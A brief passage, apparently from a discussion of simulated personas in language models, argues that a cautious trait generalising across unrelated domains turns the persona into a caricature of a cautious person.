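A slower decline isn't always better, either. A real person's caution with money is weak evidence of how she drives and perhaps no evidence of her taste in music. If the persona's caution shows up in everything from investments to food, the model's behaviour has changed in general, but the persona has become a caricature of a cautious person.
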